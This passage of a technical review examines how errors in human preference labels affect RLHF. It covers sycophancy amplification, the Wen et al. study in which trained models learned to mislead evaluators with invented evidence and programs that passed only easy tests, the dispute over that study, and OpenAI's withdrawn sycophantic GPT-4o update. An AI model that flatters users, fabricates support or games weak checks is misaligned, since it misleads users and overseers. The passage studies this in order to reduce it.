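In the random-flip dataset, each evaluator is right 70% of the time on every pair. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In the hidden-mistake dataset, 90% of evaluators are right about visible mistakes and 90% are wrong about hidden ones, so two evaluators agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time on either kind of pair. A developer who selects for agreement would keep the hidden-mistake dataset and discard the random-flip dataset, although 30% of the labels are wrong in each. The developer also couldn't use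 agreement to tell pairs with hidden mistakes from pairs with visible ones.

Another common check is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model prefers the same response as the evaluator. Wu tested how well this accuracy reveals bad labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. The table gives results for the smaller of two reward models, tested against the original labels.

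| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

As in the earlier examples, random reversals mainly shrank the gaps between scores. The smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Wu also found that it matters more which labels are wrong than how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

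Wu could detect some damage because the test labels stayed the same while the training labels changed. In practice, training and test labels usually come from the same evaluators and contain the same systematic errors. A reward model that has learned those errors then scores higher on pairwise accuracy than one that has not, just as training on such labels favours the human simulator over an honest reporter.

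A better check would use pairs with known answers and vary plausibility separately from correctness. Developers could plant errors of different kinds, as Beck and colleagues did, or rewrite the same answers in a more confident tone. If evaluators' accuracy fell as the wrong answers became more polished, that would be direct evidence of correlated error. On a representative sample of pairs, the same test could estimate how much of the overall error is systematic, which none of these studies measured for an ordinary preference dataset.

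## What correlated error does to learned rewards and trained policies

Evaluators sometimes prefer a polished wrong answer to a correct one. Training a policy on their labels might reduce the effect of these mistakes, since most labels still favour better answers. It might also magnify them by steering the policy towards answers that evaluators misjudge.

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high learned reward without straying too far from its starting policy. The standard objective is to maximise

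average learned reward − (1/τ) × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

where τ is the optimisation strength. A larger τ makes straying cheaper. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(τ × learned reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two responses, this gives

new odds = starting odds × exp(τ × gap in learned reward)

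### The 30% example under training

The table shows how often the trained policy is correct when its reward model is trained on the random-flip or hidden-mistake dataset from the first section, each with 30% of its labels wrong. We assume that the reward model can tell visible mistakes from hidden ones, and that the starting policy is equally likely to give the correct or the wrong answer to every question.

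| Optimisation strength | Random flips | Visible mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Hidden-mistake dataset overall | Share of its wrong answers with hidden mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 74.4% | 96% |
| 5 | 98.6% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 75.0% | Over 99.9% |

With random flips, the learned reward is 0.85 higher for the correct answer than for the wrong one, so training still improves the policy, but more slowly than with clean labels. On questions with hidden mistakes, where the errors are correlated, the reward is 2.2 higher for the wrong answer, so training makes the policy worse. The policy gives the wrong answer 90% of the time at strength 1 and 98.8% at strength 2.

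At strength 1, both policies are correct 70% of the time, so a developer comparing overall accuracy would see no difference. As training gets stronger, one policy's accuracy approaches 100%, while the other's levels off at 75%.

The trained policy is right more often than the starting policy, but evaluators are much worse at noticing its remaining mistakes. If they accept 10% of answers with visible mistakes and 90% of answers with hidden ones, they accept 30% of the starting policy's wrong answers, 70% at strength 1 and 87% at strength 2.

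### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in general. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They prove that

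average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(τr)) / Z

where r is the learned reward and Z is the average of exp(τr). The covariance and Z both refer to the starting policy's responses. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses tend to have a higher exponential weight.

In the hidden-mistake example at strength 1, let g be 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the correct one. The wrong and correct answers have relative weights of 9 and 1, which average 5. The covariance of g and the weight is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. Dividing this by the average weight gives 2/5, so the probability of the wrong answer rises by 40 percentage points, from 50% to 90%.

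When g is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side simplifies to

p₁p₀(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting responses, and M₁ and M₀ are their average weights. Under weak optimisation, exp(τr) is close to 1 + τr, and the change is approximately

τp₁p₀ × (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses)

This is the mean-gap condition. A little training increases sycophancy if the learned reward is higher for agreement on average.

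Stronger training can have a different effect from mild training because exponential weights give more influence to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time (learned reward 4), a clumsy wrong one 65% of the time (reward 0) and a polished wrong one 5% of the time (reward 5). Wrong answers have an average reward of 0.36, so the mean-gap condition predicts improvement. The correct answer's share rises to 67% at strength 1, but falls to 45% at strength 2 and 4% at strength 5. A developer who tested only mild training would miss this decline. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of the opposite, in which agreement first rises, then falls as weight shifts to a few very high-scoring corrections.

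Their appendix contains a formula that explains such reversals. As τ increases, the average of any measure of behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy. If the measure is true reward, and the error is learned reward minus true reward, the rate is

variance of true reward + covariance of true reward and error

Training helps while this sum is positive. In the three-answer example, it first removes the clumsy answers, which the reward model scores correctly. After that, the choice is mostly between the correct answer and the polished one, where the error outweighs the difference in true reward.

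### From votes to a tilted reward

If a learned reward favours agreement, that bias must come from the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one are directly relevant, so Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. For each such pair, they convert the share of evaluators who prefer the agreeing response to a logit, then average the logits over pairs drawn from the starting policy.

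If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this statistic equals the gap in average learned reward. If they don't, the fitted model's errors might reverse the sign. The researchers prove that agreement still gets the higher average reward if the statistic exceeds

ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average difference between the real and fitted vote shares on mixed pairs, and all those shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the statistic has to exceed 0.22, which is about the value that a 56% majority on every pair would produce.

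A majority preference for agreement is not enough to make the statistic positive. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections in 60% of comparisons, while the other 10% are so obviously wrong that they win only 1%. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average logit is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09

so the average reward favours correction. The heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

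This exception gives less protection than it seems to. In the same example, training reduces agreement only if the optimisation strength is below about 0.1. At strength 1, training raises a policy's agreement from 50% to 57%, because it quickly discards the obviously wrong responses and keeps the ones that narrowly win.

### Picking the best of many responses

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, the alternative to training in which developers keep the highest-scoring of N sampled responses:

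change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Raising U to a high power leaves significant weight only on responses near the top.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. With two equally likely answers and N = 4, it picks the higher-scoring answer 94% of the time, missing it only when all four samples are the other answer. Random flips that shrink the gap between the scores from 2.2 to 0.85 therefore do no harm as long as they preserve the order, but a hidden mistake that reverses the order makes best-of-N pick the wrong answer 94% of the time.

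### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the tilt in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. They then scored the responses with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

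The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. They occurred at a similar rate across three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The instructions may have affected style as well as content, so some of the exceptions could be due to higher scores for an encouraging tone. Commercial reward models are often much larger, and their rates could differ.

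The researchers then sampled responses from another model and applied best-of-N. Sycophancy rose with N where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. This result is partly built in, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and pick the responses. But it shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses can predict how best-of-N changes sycophancy in another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

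### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

max(0, (1/τ) log(M₁/M₀))

This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one. It does not change the ranking among agreeing responses or the ranking among corrections.

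In the hidden-mistake example, M₁/M₀ is 9 at strength 1, so the penalty is 2.2, which cancels the gap and keeps the policy at 50% correct. This prevents the harm, but a developer who wants the policy to improve on its starting accuracy would need a larger penalty.

The method also needs a detector that recognises when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing responses. At strength 1, the penalty stops the other nine tenths from gaining weight over correct answers, but the missed ones still get 9 times the weight of a correct answer, and agreement rises from 50% to 64%. At strength 2 it reaches 90%, nearly all of it undetected. Shapira and colleagues warn that detectors will miss such responses, because people often imply a view without stating it and a response can endorse one through selective framing. They did not test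 their penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

### When there is little or no amplification

Training cannot increase agreement with the false belief if the starting policy never agrees with it, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. More generally, the factor p₁p₀ makes the change small when the policy already gives the true answer almost every time. If the wrong answer has a 1% probability at the start, the 2.2 gap raises it to only 8% at strength 1, compared with 90% from an even start.

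This protection weakens quickly as training gets stronger. The same policy gives the wrong answer 45% of the time at strength 2 and 88% at strength 3. Best-of-N picks the wrong answer 15% of the time with 16 samples and 63% with 100. If the wrong answer had a starting probability of one in a million, the policy would give it only 0.07% of the time even at strength 3.

Errors unrelated to quality are also less dangerous, because their covariance with true reward is zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if such errors are independent of true reward and light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, training with a KL penalty can raise true reward without limit. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent of true reward, a policy can move a little probability onto rare responses with enormous errors and reach an arbitrarily high learned reward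 with almost no gain in true reward.

### An experiment with human evaluators

The theory predicts that training on a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with people as the final judges.

In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small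 and now long out of date.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one that imitated human judgements of similar arguments and one that learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule matched people's verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other.

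For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
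| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column rises by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. In the earlier arithmetic, such a rise could accompany a real improvement, because training fixes the obvious mistakes first. Wen and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

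The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so they relied on tests instead of reading the code. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and kept its argument more consistent. This resembles deceptive inflation, in which a policy gains approval because evaluators overestimate its work.

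When the researchers trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

### A dispute over missing information

The reading experiments had a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models did not receive the passage. These models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward persuasiveness but had almost no way to tell whether the argument was true. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information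 to settle the question.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used general preferences. With the original set-up, the learned reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

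The replicators did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so their work doesn't show how convincing the new model's wrong answers were. They found that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people, but think the reported effects are inflated. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time available.

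Both results are consistent with the covariance formula. A reward model without access to the passage gives similar scores to true and false answers that are argued equally well, so training mainly makes answers better argued. With access to the passage, the reward model can reward true answers. The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about training where the reward model has the facts it needs, but it is still relevant to tasks where no evaluator can check the answer. The programming result is probably more informative because its reward detected some real faults and missed others, much as a hurried reviewer does.

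### Where sycophancy enters training

Human evaluators sometimes prefer convincing agreement to the truth, but sycophancy in a finished model does not necessarily come from their labels. Developers train a model to predict text and fine-tune it on example answers before they train it on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage in three families of open models. The table shows scores before and after preference training, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

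| Behaviour tested | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% to 48.0% | 60.5% to 63.8% | 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Echoing the user's opinions | 91.8% to 91.8% | 79.6% to 81.8% | 84.8% to 92.0% |
| Flattering or excusing the user when giving advice | 76.6% to 74.2% | 83.9% to 87.9% | 74.5% to 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points. These results are good evidence that preference training does not always amplify sycophancy, though the models were already sycophantic beforehand, and some starting scores were so high that they could hardly rise.

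*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a different result for a similar model, OLMo-3-7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation. The increase was larger when the preferred responses came from a model that was much more sycophantic than the one that produced the rejected responses. The choice of models that supply the responses can therefore amplify sycophancy even when no evaluator mistakes a false answer for a true one.

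Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every model deferred to some extent to a claim placed in the prompt, even before fine-tuning. But when a user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the untuned models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave them up more often. Yao and colleagues also point out that an answer can change because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because the model's initial answer was uncertain. A simple count of changed answers does not distinguish between these causes.

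### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

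The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

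Changing only the relative weights of two rewards can reverse a policy's behaviour. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on user ratings. The candid reply has the higher combined reward until the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. Above that share, stronger training makes the policy more flattering.

ChatGPT users also rate replies to their own messages, so they may themselves hold a misconception that the reply endorses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophancy than independent evaluators would. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

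OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if the trial relied on the same kind of approval as the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision wrong.

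## How accurate a model of the evaluator has to be

Correcting for evaluators' mistakes requires a model of how evaluators make them, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. Supporters of this approach hope that a roughly accurate model will lead to a roughly accurate reward, while sceptics suspect that even a slight inaccuracy in the model could make that reward very wrong.

Most research on this question concerns demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers which reward would explain how someone performs a task. The results don't transfer automatically to comparisons, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast number of possible actions, while an evaluator chooses between only two responses.

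### A tiny error with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about learning rewards from demonstrations. In both, the learner assumes a model of the demonstrator and picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under that model. The model's error is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

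The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. However small a divergence from that model one allows, some possible demonstrator stays within it and still leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Their reward depends on a parameter θ, which favours low numbers when it is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner sees the person pick 1 and concludes that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with such a low θ greatly overvalue numbers in a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing the interval brings their overall behaviour arbitrarily close to the learner's model, but the inferred θ is still wrong by almost the whole range.

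Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. Such a bias is even harder to construct for a single comparison, where there is no tiny interval it could be confined to. If a model predicts that 90% of evaluators will choose the correct answer and only 10% do, the divergence on that pair is 1.76, which is large.

But an average over many pairs can hide such an error. If these pairs make up 1% of the data and the model is perfect on the rest, the average divergence is only 0.018. A model of the evaluator can therefore look accurate overall while being completely wrong about hidden mistakes, which are the mistakes training reinforces.

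### What log-concavity demands

The encouraging result requires behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the reward. Under that condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each choice's probability curves as the reward changes. In plain words, once raising a reward has started to make a choice less likely, raising it further must not make that choice more likely again. The word "strongly" adds that the curve must never become too flat, so every choice has to carry some information about the reward.

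Ordinary behaviour can break this rule. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

An evaluator who favours plausible answers can satisfy log-concavity. Suppose they add a fixed bonus to a polished wrong answer and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The bonus shifts the curve without changing its shape, so the curve stays log-concave. The table applies the theorem to one pair in which the correct answer is truly better by 2.2. The learner ignores the bonus and considers gaps between −2.2 and 2.2.

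| Bonus for polish | Labels for the correct answer | KL divergence | Inferred gap | Squared error | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.002 | +2.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.07 | +1.2 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 4.4 | 10% | 1.76 | −2.2 | 19 | About 2,600 |

A small bias does little harm, as the theorem guarantees. With the large bias from the hidden-mistake dataset, the theorem's condition still holds, but its guarantee is useless. Improving the model of the evaluator lowers the upper bound on the error, though the error itself could rise as the model improves.

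Other evaluators who favour plausible answers would break the condition. Someone indifferent to correctness might choose the correct but clumsy answer 40% of the time. Someone who cares a little, and takes polish as a sign of correctness, might choose it 20% of the time, while someone who cares enough to check might choose it 90% of the time. The share falls and then rises as concern for correctness grows, so a 40% share fits two different sets of values. The condition also fails if evaluators can't see the difference between the answers at all, because their choices then carry no information about it.

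Strong log-concavity is also a problem for large reward models, because it requires each choice to be informative about every parameter, and a label on one pair usually depends on only a few features.

### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested whether what the theorem suggests holds for natural biases. On three small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or take a dangerous route to a larger reward whose size the learner had to infer. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged the physics or were still learning.

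For the human data, ten people played a simplified version of Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the group, then gave the learner models ranging from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The demonstrator was a policy trained on pooled human play, and the series of models led directly to the right answer, whereas researchers improving a model in practice don't know which direction leads there. Each test also had only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that the unlimited ambiguity described earlier is absent.

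### Getting the type of mistake right

A model of the evaluator may not need to be precise if it captures the right type of mistake. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward after watching each demonstrator.

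When the learner knew the bias exactly, most types of irrational demonstrator could be more informative than a rational one. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver was optimizing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

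Random mistakes can also be informative. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so their error rate reveals the size of the gap, while a perfectly rational person's choices reveal only which option is better.

The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the person. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. The wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the two rewards are almost equal.

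A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. Chan and colleagues add that a learner still needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality, rather than just avoid the harm from it.

These were all simulated demonstrations, but the hidden-mistake dataset suggests how the point might apply to comparisons. In that dataset, a polish bonus of 4.4 turns a true gap of +2.2 into a fitted gap of −2.2. A learner that assumes a bonus of 3 infers a gap of +0.8, which is too small but has the right sign. One that assumes a bonus of 2 infers −0.2 and still ranks the wrong answer higher. To rank the answers correctly, the learner therefore has to identify which ones benefit from polish and correct for more than half of the effect.

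### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

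The researchers simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid, and varied which routes the person and the robot considered possible. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of error, but some types caused large losses in a few cases.

The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one. It was 2.06, with a largest loss of 24.7, when each list contained options that the other lacked and the person lacked the best one. In the worst cases, the person's best option was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should generally assume people have many options, which makes such errors less likely.

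Comparisons avoid most of this problem because the developer chose the two responses and knows that the evaluator saw both. But the evaluator can still overlook part of a response, as the shopper overlooked the second pack. A learner that assumes the evaluator read everything may then mistake the oversight for a preference.

### Why some theorists are more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard for demonstrations. They call a model robust to an error if the learner still always infers a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks every policy in the same order. A nearly right reward fails this standard, so their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that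 two rewards rank all policies identically.

The follow-up shows that two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical behaviour. This is true of every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. For example, if option a is better than option b by 0.01, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 50.25% of people will choose a, and if a is worse by 0.01, it predicts 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the model is therefore enough to reverse the inferred order.

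Hong and colleagues would count this as an error of only 0.02, whereas Skalse and Abate count it as a complete reversal. If people are almost indifferent, the reversal does little harm. But votes can be close even when the true rewards differ greatly, as in the earlier 55% examples, and a small error in the model could then be harmful.

Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumptions behind the more optimistic theorem. The theorem requires a single reward to fit the data best, which is rarely true in practice. It also assumes strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues don't establish how often that holds.

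Their other negative results concern the discount factor, which sets how much people value later rewards, and the assumed effects of actions. An arbitrarily small error in either can produce a reward at least halfway along the scale of distance from the true reward, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 receives 900 for entering a room and pays 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The total is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so these amounts don't affect their behaviour and a learner can't rule them out. With a discount factor of 0.91, the total is −10. Because both amounts can be scaled up without limit and still cancel at 0.9, they can outweigh the other rewards at 0.91.

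These results are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, as long as the true one is kept. The results about discounting and the effects of actions also have no direct counterpart when an evaluator compares two finished answers, because nothing happens after the choice.

In their theory, an incorrect β is harmless because, with unlimited data, it only rescales the reward. Overestimating β causes the harm described earlier when a learner has little feedback or combines several kinds of it.

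### Small errors in the belief matrix

For comparisons, the most relevant guarantee is Theorem 5.4 in the paper that introduced the belief matrix. It assumes that the ambiguity is zero, so a learner with the correct matrix B could recover the true return G up to a constant. The learner instead uses a slightly wrong matrix, and looks for the return that best reproduces the evaluator's believed returns. If the error in the matrix is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

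error in the inferred return ≤ ρ × (size of G) × K

where K depends on B. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs halves this limit. The theorem also leads to a limit on how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

K can be very large if the evaluator's beliefs come close to leaving the return ambiguous. In the NumPy example, the learner divides the believed gain from a silent log by its estimate of p_default, the evaluator's confidence that the installation succeeded. The correct result is 5. In each row of the table, the estimate of p_default is too low by 0.05.

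| True p_default | Assumed p_default | Believed gain | Inferred value of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

The same error barely changes the inferred value when the evaluator is confident that the installation succeeded, but doubles it when they strongly doubt that it did. The theorem gives no guarantee if ambiguity is already present.

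### Can language models predict what people miss?

For open-ended tasks, the proposal by Lang and Forré relies on a language model that shares the evaluators' blind spots.

Recent evidence suggests that prompting a language model won't by itself produce an accurate model of the evaluator. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared language models with 50 people on a set of memory tasks. The models got nearly everything right, and still failed to match people closely when the researchers prompted them to act like humans with limited memory. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of doing better than less advanced models.

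*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked seven open models to play students with particular misconceptions. A convincing student should change an answer when feedback addresses the misconception, but not when the feedback is irrelevant. The models changed their answers at a similarly high rate whatever the feedback was.

Models also have trouble predicting what persuades people, a task close to predicting what people find plausible. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models simulated people who read comments and then reconsidered their opinions. Every model misjudged the participants' initial opinions. Supplying the real initial opinions removed the detectable bias in some models' simulated final opinions, but the models still couldn't predict which comments people would find most convincing.

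A model of the evaluator also has to capture how much each mistake matters to people. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) tested this with faulty descriptions of images. Several language models, including GPT-4o, were lenient about wrong colours, which people considered serious. Only Doubao ranked the types of error as people did.

A model of an evaluator's beliefs has to reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, and more capable language models may be worse at this. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but on questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer instead of the human one.

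This gives some support to Lang and Forré's suggestion of using an earlier, less capable version of the model, although a weak model may not make the same mistakes as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence that the mistakes overlap. It changed single words in everyday cause-and-effect problems and found that the same changes tended to make both people and models fail.

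*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. A belief model with this weakness would correct the learned reward in the right direction but by too little. In the hidden-mistake example, correcting for less than half of the polish bonus leaves the wrong answer with the higher reward.

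The same paper describes a possible remedy that its researchers are still exploring. A second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method, and the simulated person gets to use that knowledge with that probability. A developer could adapt this to evaluators by estimating how likely an evaluator is to notice each mistake.

None of these studies tested whether models can predict which wrong answers preference evaluators will accept, so the evidence against the proposal is indirect. Most of the studies relied on prompting, and training a model on people's actual mistakes might work better. Developers could get that training data by planting errors for evaluators to judge, since ordinary preference labels can't supply it. They could then test the model's predictions on kinds of error left out of its training data.
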